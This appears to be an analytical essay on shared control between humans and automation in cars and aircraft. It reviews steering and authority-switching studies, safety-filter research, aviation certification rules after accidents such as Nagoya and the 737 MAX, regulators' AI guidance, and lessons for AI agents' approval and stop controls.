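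George and colleagues compared force feedback with traded control when the automation steered towards a motorcyclist. With force feedback, drivers reacted sooner, applied less peak torque and kept a longer time to collision, though the last difference was only about a third of a standard deviation. The average conflict between the driver's torque and the machine's did not clearly differ. The experimenters detected drivers' reactions differently in the two set-ups, so part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. The traded version also gave no warnings or takeover requests, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of force feedback.

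Conflict between a driver and an assistance system can reduce steering accuracy as well as increase effort. In a computer simulation described in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), the car strayed at most 0.25 metres sideways when the driver and the assistance agreed. It strayed 0.64 metres when a tense driver fought the assistance, and 0.35 metres when a relaxed driver had no assistance. The drivers were mathematical models, so the figures illustrate how conflict can worsen steering but are not measurements of real people's behaviour.

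A driver may push less because the machine is right or because they have given in to it, so low effort is not always a good sign. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the strongest guidance reduced drivers' own steering torque the most, yet the wheel moved more than it did without guidance. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) tested 18 people making lane changes in a simulator and found that distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the guidance when its strength was fixed. In the spring formula, a looser grip lowers kₕ and raises the machine's share, so a driver can hand over control without deciding to.

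The same experiment tested guidance that adjusted its strength to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles. This guidance reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with both manual steering and fixed guidance. Unlike MCAS, such a system takes the person's effort into account.

There is less evidence for aircraft. Goodrich and colleagues built a flight-simulator system based on horse riding, with a "loose-rein" mode in which the automation leads and a "tight-rein" mode in which the pilot leads. Abbink and colleagues found little published testing of it by 2011. In *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues modelled a stick whose forces help the pilot stay within the aircraft's limits. They warn that such features may make the aircraft much less agile.

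Most of the studies that Abbink and colleagues reviewed compared force feedback with manual control, not with an autopilot that a person supervises. These studies also tended to assume that the machine's guidance was perfect. Force feedback may help people keep their skills and notice automation errors, but the review found no proof of either.

### Comparing the costs of switching control

A switching rule gives either the person or the machine full control at any moment, so it cannot average two safe plans into one that causes a crash. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) identifies frequent transfers of control as the main drawback of switching. If a rule gives the human control whenever an error exceeds some limit, control can pass back and forth while the error hovers around that limit.

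Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, base the decision on expected future costs instead. A cost here is a score that the designer defines, which may include tracking errors, energy and the human's attention. Suppose that the machine has control, and define:

- Vₘ: the expected future cost if the machine keeps control
- Vₕ: the expected future cost if the human has control
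- sₕ: the human's cost of taking over, such as the effort of turning their attention to the task
- sₘ: the machine's cost of taking part in an agreed handover
- w: the chance that the human's override takes effect

The human and the machine then have three sensible choices.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | Vₘ |
| The human overrides the machine | sₕ + wVₕ + (1 − w)Vₘ |
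| Both agree to hand control to the human | sₕ + sₘ + Vₕ |

Let G = Vₘ − Vₕ, the future saving from having the human in control. Overriding costs less than leaving the machine alone when G exceeds sₕ/w. An agreed handover costs less than overriding when G exceeds sₘ/(1 − w), because an agreed handover always works in this model.

Take sₕ = 0.3, sₘ = 0.2 and w = 0.75. The machine should keep control while G is below 0.4, the human should override it when G is between 0.4 and 0.8, and they should agree on a handover above that. A less reliable override narrows the middle range, which disappears when w falls below:

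sₕ/(sₕ + sₘ) = 0.6

Below that point, the comparison is between leaving the machine in control and an agreed handover, which is worthwhile once G exceeds sₕ + sₘ, or 0.5. The published rule omits this comparison, so if w is 0.3, it keeps the machine in control until G reaches 1, although an agreed handover is already worthwhile above 0.5.

When the human has control, the machine can take over only by agreement. Whether control passes to the human or to the machine, the model assumes that both minimise the same cost. That assumption would have failed at Nagoya, where the crew were trying to land while the autopilots were commanding a climb. *Flip Co-op* extends the method to cases where the goals differ somewhat.

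### The chance that the human overrides

Banik and Hovakimyan give w two meanings. In *Principled Authority Switching* it is the human's tendency to intervene, while in *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) it is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The formula fits the second meaning better, because the human incurs sₕ even when the override has no effect, and someone who never tried to intervene would not incur it. The distinction matters to designers because an alarm might rouse an inattentive pilot but would not fix a slow disconnect switch.

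They propose estimating the propensity by counting how often the human overrides the machine when it has not asked for help. A low count could mean that the human is inattentive, or that the machine rarely needs correcting. Under the rule, the designer would alert the human in both cases. To tell them apart, the designer would have to count only the occasions when an override was needed, which requires an independent way of knowing that the machine was wrong.

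### Simulated tests of switching

In *Principled Authority Switching*, Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule only in simulation, with mathematical controllers representing both the human and the machine. A small drone had to descend to a target height within three seconds. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs.

| Rule | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison | 40.5 | 1.8 |
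| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Switching by cost comparison gave a 6% lower cost than leaving the human in control and an 11% lower cost than leaving the machine in control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict these results. The error-limit rule did worse than never switching, so bringing in a human at the wrong time can be worse than not bringing one in. A rule that minimises a particular cost should do well when the experimenter scores it by that cost, so the test shows that the mathematics can work but not that the chosen costs describe what matters to a pilot.

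*Flip-Team* reports a simulated lane-keeping task in which the cost comparison reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% relative to the machine alone, but by only about 1% relative to the simulated human alone. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from giving control to the simulated human, which was the better driver.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) reports a test of a switching method with people. Displays showed how much capacity the aircraft's control surfaces had left. For example, if a surface can move 10 units and the autopilot is using 8, 20% remains. The pilot took over when this reserve became too small and did not have to wait for the autopilot to disengage. In a second version, the pilot left the autopilot on and helped it by estimating two of its settings.

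Both versions reduced tracking errors and left more capacity in reserve in simulated failures. The participants were one airline pilot and several university students, so this is early evidence. The method addresses Bainbridge's worry that automation can hide a growing fault. At Nagoya, a display of the remaining elevator capacity might have shown the crew that it was running out.

### How a workload rule can adapt to a fault

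Designers can also use the pilot's workload to decide how much assistance to allow, since a busy pilot may need help and an idle one may lose track of the flight. But faulty assistance also increases the pilot's workload, so a rule that gives the machine a larger share of control when workload is high will give a faulty machine more control.

A limit on workload can fail too, if the limit moves. Suppose a rule lets the workload rise no more than 20% above its recent average. Faulty automation starts pushing the nose down, the pilot pushes back, and the workload rises by 15%. The rule allows this, and once the average has caught up, the rule allows another 15%. Five such increases double the pilot's workload without breaking the limit.

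Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, show a similar drift in their own earlier method. That method set limits on workload based on the flight as it actually developed with the assistance on, so the limits were not independent of the assistance they were meant to restrain. In a simulation where the autopilot's command slowly drifted, the limits drifted with it and the faulty assistance continued.

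### A baseline without assistance

Uzun and Yildiz's remedy starts with a simulation of the same aircraft flown by a simulated pilot without assistance. The simulation begins from the real aircraft's condition when the assistance is switched on. The workload limits come from this simulation, so a fault in the real assistance cannot change them.

In their design the machine's command is added to the pilot's, so u = h + m. They define workload, W, from the size of the pilot's command and how fast it changes:

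W = h² + (dh/dt)²

This measures activity at the stick and leaves out thinking, talking and reading checklists.

The next part of the remedy limits how far the real flight may depart from the simulated one. Let e be the list of differences between them in speed, angle of attack, pitch rate, pitch angle and the state of the pilot model. The rule requires:

eᵀQe ≤ η²

The matrix Q turns the list into a single number, giving more weight to differences that would keep affecting the pilot's command if the assistance stopped now. The designer chooses η, the largest departure allowed. Because some departure is allowed, the workload limits are wide enough to accommodate its effects.

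A barrier function enforces each limit. It is a quantity, b, that stays positive while the system is inside the limit and reaches zero at the edge. For the departure limit, b = η² − eᵀQe. The rule requires:

db/dt ≥ −γb

Here γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. If γ is 10 per second and b is 0.005, b may fall by up to 0.05 per second. When b is 0.0005, it may fall at only a tenth of that rate. At each moment, a filter considers only assistance that satisfies the rule for the departure limit and for the upper and lower workload limits, and selects the option closest to what the automation requested.

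If the model is correct, switching off the assistance always satisfies all of these rules. The simulated flight has no assistance, so once the real assistance stops, the two flights cannot drift further apart by this measure. The filter therefore always has at least one permitted choice, which the safety layer on the simulated surveillance aircraft was not guaranteed to have.

### The F-16 simulation

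Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 and a pilot trying to follow a changing pitch angle. The assistance was a copy of the pilot model and came on after ten seconds. They tested it working normally and with four faults. The pilot alone had a typical tracking error of 0.0613 radians, or about 3.5 degrees. The table shows how the assistance changed that error.

| Assistance | Change in error without the filter | Change in error with the filter |
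|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Command drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Command stays frozen | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Command has the wrong sign | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Command is 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from the faults, though when the sign was reversed the pilot still did 11% worse than with no assistance. It also removed more than half of the benefit of good assistance, because it restricts any large departure from what the pilot would have done alone, including an improvement.

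In designs like this, the filter's overall effect on error depends on how often the assistance fails. With these figures, the filter increases error by about 17 percentage points in normal operation and reduces it by about 51 when the sign is reversed. It would lower average error only if such a fault were present more than about a quarter of the time. Real faults are far rarer, so the filter has to be justified by preventing accidents, which do much more harm than an ordinary tracking error.

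### When the pilot model is wrong

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The pilot must behave like a fixed linear model, in which doubling the error doubles the response. The filter must have access to the pilot's target pitch angle. The aircraft must also be stable when the pilot flies it without the assistance. In the simulation, the aircraft's own stabilising feedback stayed on throughout, even when the assistance was disengaged.

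Uzun and Yildiz tested only a simulated pilot that matched the model exactly. A real pilot may be tired or startled, or may turn away from the planned path to avoid another aircraft. The real flight would then differ from the simulated one even with no assistance, and the filter could treat the pilot's own decision as the effect of a fault. If the difference grew past the limit, switching off the assistance might no longer satisfy the rule, and the filter could require assistance that pushed the aircraft back towards what the model pilot would have done. A designer could prevent this by making the filter disengage whenever the limit is broken, but the proof would not cover that extra rule.

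Disengaging the machine also has to remove its influence. In the F-16 model, the extra command disappears as soon as the assistance stops, but at Nagoya the extreme trim remained after the autopilots disconnected. A baseline for that aircraft would have to include the stabiliser's position, and the filter would have to act before the trim had moved too far for the pilot to manage.

### Transparency, predictability and wrong models

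| Rule | What the person can perceive | How predictable the result is | If the model of the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Only the vehicle's combined response | Poor if the machine's command or share is hidden | A fixed share is unaffected; a share based on a guessed goal may favour the wrong one |
| Force feedback | The machine's push and the position of the control | Good while the guidance is steady and easy to override | The machine pushes the wrong way, but the person can feel it and resist |
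| Cost-based switching | Who has control, if the display shows it | Poor unless the person knows roughly when a switch will come | Control may change at the wrong time, or the rule may rely on an override that never comes |
| Barrier function with a baseline | Little, unless a display shows when the filter is acting | Good for the size of the departure, but the pilot cannot see the limit | The limits no longer guarantee anything |

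Force feedback works best when the machine's model of the person is wrong, because the person can correct the machine by pushing back. This requires that the machine's force be limited and that the person be alert enough to respond. It would not help an unconscious pilot, and a distracted one may follow the machine's push without noticing. A designer could combine force feedback with a barrier function that limits the assistance.

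Even force feedback can lead people to think a machine understands them when it doesn't. Drivers in the experiment by George and colleagues felt that the car understood them better when their torque conflicted less with the machine's, although the car was following a recorded path and did not adapt to anyone. Similarly, a pilot who feels no resistance can tell that the machine is not opposing the current input, but not whether it is controlling the aircraft toward the same goal.

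## What aviation requires of joint-control design

Regulators require airliner designs to achieve certain results, such as letting a pilot override the autopilot safely, but let manufacturers choose the blending or switching rule. Many of these requirements were added after accidents. The main standards are the FAA's Part 25 and EASA's CS-25, which largely agree and share paragraph numbers.

| Failure | What the standards or guidance now require | Where |
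|---|---|---|
| The pilot and the autopilot both try to control the aircraft | Pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard | 25.1329 |
| The pilot cannot quickly stop the automation | A disconnect button for each pilot, on the control wheel or stick | 25.1329 |
| The pilot mistakes the mode | A display of the active mode and of changes the automation makes by itself | 25.1329 |
| The autopilot reaches its limit without warning | An alert while the pilot can still act | Guidance on 25.1329 |
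| One faulty sensor endangers the aircraft | No single failure may be catastrophic | 25.1309 |
| The designer expects too much of the pilot | Equipment that behaves predictably and helps pilots manage the errors they are likely to make | 25.1302 |

### Overriding and disconnecting the autopilot

The FAA rewrote paragraph 25.1329, which covers autopilots and autothrottles, in 2006. An autopilot on a new design must not create a hazard when a pilot pushes or pulls against it, as the A300's did at Nagoya. A manufacturer can meet this requirement by making the autopilot disconnect under a firm push or by stopping it from trimming against the pilot. When the autopilot disconnects for any reason, both pilots must get a visible and audible warning that they can't confuse with any other, so that neither believes the autopilot is still flying.

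The best evidence for the override rule comes from the Nagoya accident, which happened before the rule existed. Japan's investigators concluded that an automatic disconnection would have prevented the extreme trim. This is a strong case against the old design, but it does not show which replacement works better.

The 2006 rule also requires that switching off the autopilot in normal conditions cause no more than a minor disturbance, so the autopilot must not build up a large trim unnoticed. But the rule does not cover every system that moves the controls. MCAS was part of the flight controls and worked only when the autopilot was off, so the autopilot's disconnect button could not stop it.

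### Visible modes and approaching limits

A switch shows what the pilot selected, which may not be what the automation is doing. Under paragraph 25.1329, switch position is therefore not an acceptable indication of the mode. The display must show the current mode and any modes that are waiting to start.

Pilots can miss a mode change even when the display shows it. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study that tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and heading much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check their own mode selections or to notice automatic mode changes, and some looked at a label without working out what it implied.

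In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall at San Francisco, killing three people. Its autothrottle had switched to a mode that no longer maintained airspeed. The display showed this, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted in time. The NTSB blamed the crew's flying and monitoring, as well as the complexity of the automation and how manuals and training described it.

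A label is therefore a weak defence by itself. The 2006 rule adds a stronger one by also requiring the automation to have some means of keeping the aircraft within its normal range of speeds. That protects a crew who have misread the mode, provided the airspeed reading is correct.

Guidance on the same paragraph calls for an alert before an autopilot runs out of control authority, a principle nicknamed "bark before bite". An autopilot can hold an aircraft steady against ice or a failed engine until it has no more control movement left. If it then disconnects, the pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is hard to hold. On China Airlines flight 006, the autopilot had been using nearly all the roll control available to it to counter a failed engine, and the 747 rolled over after the captain switched it off.

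The main evidence for such an alert comes from accidents of this kind. The small simulator study by Eraslan and colleagues, in which pilots could see how much control capacity remained, also supports using one. However, nobody has measured how many accidents the alerts have prevented.

### Independent sensors and clearer alarms

In August 2024 the FAA revised paragraph 25.1309 to state that no single failure may cause a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely. EASA already had such a rule. Boeing had not considered MCAS's reliance on one sensor a violation of the principle, because it had classified a false activation as manageable. The rule therefore depends on correctly judging how pilots will respond.

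Sensors of the same design can also share a weakness. After flight 447, EASA ordered airlines to replace at least two of the three Pitot probes on affected Airbus aircraft with another manufacturer's model, which left some aircraft with a mix of designs. Probes of different designs are less likely to ice up at the same time, though none is immune to ice.

When sensors fail, the crew need to know which fault caused the alarms. Paragraph 25.1322 requires alerts to show how urgent they are and to help pilots identify the problem and respond. But new standards normally apply only to new designs, and a manufacturer that updates an old design can often follow some of the old rules instead. The 737 MAX, for example, did not have to meet all of 25.1322.

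EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) includes a new task to make the alerting systems of airliners already flying comply with this standard "to the maximum extent possible". It schedules public consultation for 2028 and a decision for 2029, ten years after the Ethiopian crash. EASA may also propose better training to go with the design changes, and is funding research into ways of detecting faulty air data.

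The US Congress exempted two later versions of the 737 MAX from a deadline for modern alerting systems. But it required Boeing to add a calculated angle of attack to check the readings from the two sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

### Certification after the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After the two MAX crashes, Congress limited this practice in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020.

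Under the act, a manufacturer has to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The flight manuals must describe the system and what pilots should do when it malfunctions.

The act also prevents the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked the human-factors assumptions behind it. This addresses Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds. In September 2019 the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers consider the effect of every alarm a failure would set off, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

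A realistic test would use ordinary airline pilots who do not know which failure is coming, and would sound all the alarms that the failure would trigger. If 19 of 20 such pilots respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 25% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval), because the sample is so small. It is therefore much easier to disprove an assumption with a simulator test than to prove one. Where a late response would be catastrophic, a design that does not depend on a quick response is safer.

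Paragraph 25.1302, which EASA adopted several years before the FAA did in 2013, similarly requires equipment to behave predictably and, as far as practicable, to let the crew manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect. It does not cover errors of manual flying skill.

The act set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture and its delegated certification work. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing still gave human factors too little weight and pilots too little say in design. This was the kind of weakness that had produced MCAS, and the panel found it three years after Congress changed what Boeing must disclose. It is too early to tell from accident rates whether the law has made new aircraft safer.

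### Crew resource management and monitoring duties

Crew resource management is training in how a crew share information, divide work and challenge each other. It spread after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had information that the crew needed but did not use. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, although the other crew members had mentioned the fuel. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began its training programme in 1981. American and European rules now require such training for airline crews.

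In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and often behaved better in simulators, but the evidence did not show that the courses reduced accidents. Accidents are too rare for an airline to detect such an effect by comparing trained and untrained crews, and no regulator would now let an airline leave crews untrained.

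Both regulators have since made monitoring more explicit. A US rule that airlines had to meet by March 2019 requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to perform monitoring duties, and airlines must train pilots for them. European guidance on crew resource management covers monitoring and intervention, the use of automation, and surprise and startle. Explicit monitoring duties partly address social loafing.

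The method applies only partly to the automation. A captain can ask a first officer why the aircraft is climbing, but most automation can only display a mode label. The EASA proposals on AI are intended to close some of that gap.

### Training in manual flight

The American rule that covers monitoring also requires airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator. The exercises include slow flight, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovery from a full stall. Older training often stopped before the full stall. EASA recommended in 2013 that airlines include manual flying in recurrent training and, where suitable, on ordinary flights. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management is similar.

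These exercises match the failures on flight 447 better than routine hand-flying does. But pilots who know the next exercise is a stall do not have to recognise it. In an experiment that Annemarie Landman and colleagues published in 2018, two groups of ten pilots practised handling a control problem. The group that practised it in varied and unpredictable forms did better when a new problem surprised them. The study is small, but it supports varying the failures in training and not announcing them. This would also exercise the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest.

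### European rules for AI

Machine learning makes several of these requirements harder to meet, because a manual cannot fully describe behaviour that nobody wrote as rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA drafted the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

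The proposal is not yet binding. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not replied to the comments in September. A further proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The June 2026 concept paper extends to advanced automation whose user may be remote or absent, but it has less legal force. EASA took comments on it until 12 August and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA will next consolidate this guidance, so a manufacturer can use the paper to anticipate future rules but not as an approved means of compliance.

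In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA says that oversight has to include training, clear responsibility, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover afterwards, not just a human "in the loop". Regulators should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The roles of Uber's test operator in Tempe and of a pilot who had to diagnose MCAS from a shaking control column would not meet that standard.

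Recovery is a valuable item on that list because designers often plan only for the override. An AI system that has steered an aircraft towards high ground may hand over control as soon as the pilot asks, but too late for the aircraft to climb clear. The designer has to show that the pilot can regain a safe path from wherever the system may leave the aircraft.

EASA also wants explanations to suit the user and the situation. A pilot in a descent may need only "left airspeed unreliable", while an investigator needs the data behind that conclusion. An explanation can do harm if it mainly makes the advice more convincing. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. A useful explanation would point the pilot to evidence they can check, such as a standby instrument.

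The aviation site 120magl summarises the proposal as requiring systems to support shared awareness between the human and the AI, changes in who does which task, and error management. Moving tasks to the machine when the pilot is busy could help, but each change is a small handover, and a pilot who misses one may believe the machine is still monitoring the fuel. An AI system that reallocates tasks by itself therefore needs something like a mode display, and perhaps a spoken acknowledgement.

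EASA's 2024 concept paper uses an imagined cockpit assistant called Proxima as one example to try out its guidance on teams of pilots and AI. FOR-DEC AI, a more modest system from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, reached the finals of an EASA competition in September 2026. According to Ryan, it organises information, compares options and identifies uncertainty, but leaves the decision to the pilot. Automation bias is still a risk, because the software chooses which options the pilot sees.

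In its paper for the Asian and Pacific conference, EASA suggests that organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible if reviewers really do this, but a reviewer who sees the tool's answer first and then looks for confirmation is not independent, as the radiology experiments showed. An organisation that claims this exemption should have to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

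### The FAA's approach to AI

In July 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is a plan rather than a draft regulation. Under it, the FAA would work within existing aviation rules where possible, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. The roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. An inspector can test and approve a fixed version of the first kind, but the second needs repeated checks because it keeps changing.

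The two regulators also describe AI differently. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", while the FAA advises against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool for which humans remain responsible. The difference is partly one of wording, since both want testing in proportion to the risk. But the word "teammate" could lead pilots to expect understanding that the software lacks, and the word "tool" leaves out that pilots may have to settle with the software who is flying.

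The European approach gives manufacturers more detail on what a regulator may ask about explanation and teamwork. The American approach is easier to adjust to each product but gives manufacturers less certainty in advance. Neither has a long enough record of approved cockpit systems to show which produces safer designs.

### EASA's timetable for reduced crews

American airline rules require at least two pilots. EASA has been considering whether to let one pilot rest while the other flies in cruise, provided there is "an equivalent or higher level of safety".

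In January 2025 EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). A study it commissioned then failed to demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes the result as a pause. Before EASA reconsiders, cockpits will need systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

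EASA calls this a "smart cockpit", according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The 2030 target is therefore for deciding on rules, not for the first such flight, and it depends on equipment that manufacturers have yet to prove.

Unions oppose the proposal. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls it cost-cutting in *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page from November 2026. The federation also argues that it would hurt the future supply of pilots, because first officers learn to be captains by sitting beside one. This argument is fair even for flights with one pilot resting, since a first officer who sleeps or flies alone in cruise spends less time watching an experienced colleague. Simulators could replace some of that experience.

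### The FAA's withdrawal of the Citation exemptions

Some business jets already fly with one pilot. Cessna's Citation family includes models certified for a single pilot and others that need two. Since 1984, the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain two-pilot models, but in September 2026 it decided to stop granting them. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) covers eight groups of older models, including the Citation II, V, Bravo and Encore.

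Much of the FAA's case is about compliance. The exemptions had gone to training companies, which trained and checked pilots and then endorsed their logbooks. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, required flight training done in the wrong kind of simulator, and falsified checks. The FAA withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 companies in one category. These companies had no continuing connection with the pilots they had endorsed, so a pilot might not learn that an exemption had ended.

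The FAA also cites accidents involving the exempted models. In May 2025, one of these aircraft crashed, killing six people on board. Its pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. Another crashed in North Carolina in December 2025 without a qualified second pilot. Investigators had not established the cause of either crash, so it is not yet known whether a second pilot would have helped.

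The statistical evidence is less clear than the FAA's public statements suggest. In its notice, the FAA says that over 18 years, Citations certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for and flown by one pilot. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, made a different comparison, saying that the exempted single-pilot flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations.

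Only Bedford's comparison addresses the value of a second pilot. The notice compares different aircraft, all flown by one pilot, and some of the single-pilot models have newer cockpits. Its accident rates are also per aircraft, not per hour flown. If each exempted jet flew twice as many hours as the single-pilot models, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour.

Industry groups asked the FAA to release its data and objected that an all-or-nothing decision punishes pilots who followed the rules, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). They proposed allowing single-pilot flights with extra training and an approved aircraft modification. AIN reports that Bedford was willing to keep talking.

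When the FAA granted the first exemption, it reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety and that the flights would provide data for later rules. Forty years later, the FAA published a comparison but still could not isolate the effect of removing the second pilot. The compliance failures are reason enough to end this scheme, and they are also relevant to reduced airline crews. A reduced crew may be safe under certain conditions, but a regulator must be able to check that every operator meets them.

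### What transfers to cars

Some of aviation's requirements would suit cars with little change. A driver needs to know whether the car is steering, how to make it stop steering and what it will do afterwards. On some cars, turning the wheel ends the steering assistance but leaves the speed control on, while on others the steering assistance later resumes by itself. A common standard for how these systems disconnect would help people who rent or share cars. The car should also have a sensor or method of braking that does not depend on the system it is checking.

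Pilot training is much harder to transfer to cars. Airline pilots qualify on a particular aircraft type and return to the simulator regularly, but most drivers take one test in their lives and may never read the manual. A carmaker can also change how a car behaves overnight with a software update. The MAX reforms suggest that carmakers should disclose any change in how the car steers, brakes or hands over control. But drivers have less training than pilots and are less likely to study the notice, so a car's safety has to depend less on what its driver knows.

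Drivers also have less time to respond than pilots. Flight 447's crew had more than four minutes, though they could not use them to recover the aircraft, while a driver may have two seconds. This strengthens the argument for a car that can stop safely by itself.

Aviation also learns from events that don't end in a crash. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system in which pilots can describe their own mistakes with some protection from penalties. Drivers have no widely used equivalent, although cars can record such events automatically. Reporting is not enough unless someone has the power to act on the reports. Airbus knew of three earlier conflicts with the autopilot before the Nagoya crash, but the modification that would have helped was optional.

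### What transfers to AI agents

Supervisors of AI agents can apply the rule on validating human responses more directly. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a coding agent's dangerous command, so a company should not count human approval of commands as a strong safeguard unless its own tests give a much better result. It can run those tests with little effort by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests into ordinary work.

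Many agents also have an advantage over aircraft because they can wait. A coding agent can hold a change for an hour while a reviewer examines it, and the reviewer can often restore the previous version. When the work allows such a delay, giving the reviewer too little time to react is a design choice. The delay helps only if the reviewer uses it to check the change, and it cannot undo a payment or message already sent.

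An agent's stop control needs to be designed as carefully as an autopilot's disconnect button. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data split between two places, much as disconnecting the A300's autopilot left the stabiliser out of trim. Before an agent starts, its designers should know how a person could stop it at each stage and return the system to a working state.

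Aviation's statistical methods transfer less well to AI. An airliner type may fly for decades with the same basic controls, so a fault on one aircraft is a useful warning to every other operator. Developers replace AI models every few months, and the same agent may write software for one customer and send emails for another. A good record with one version or task is therefore weaker evidence about the next. Developers can still test each new version against descriptions of past failures, but they cannot assume the old failure rate still applies.
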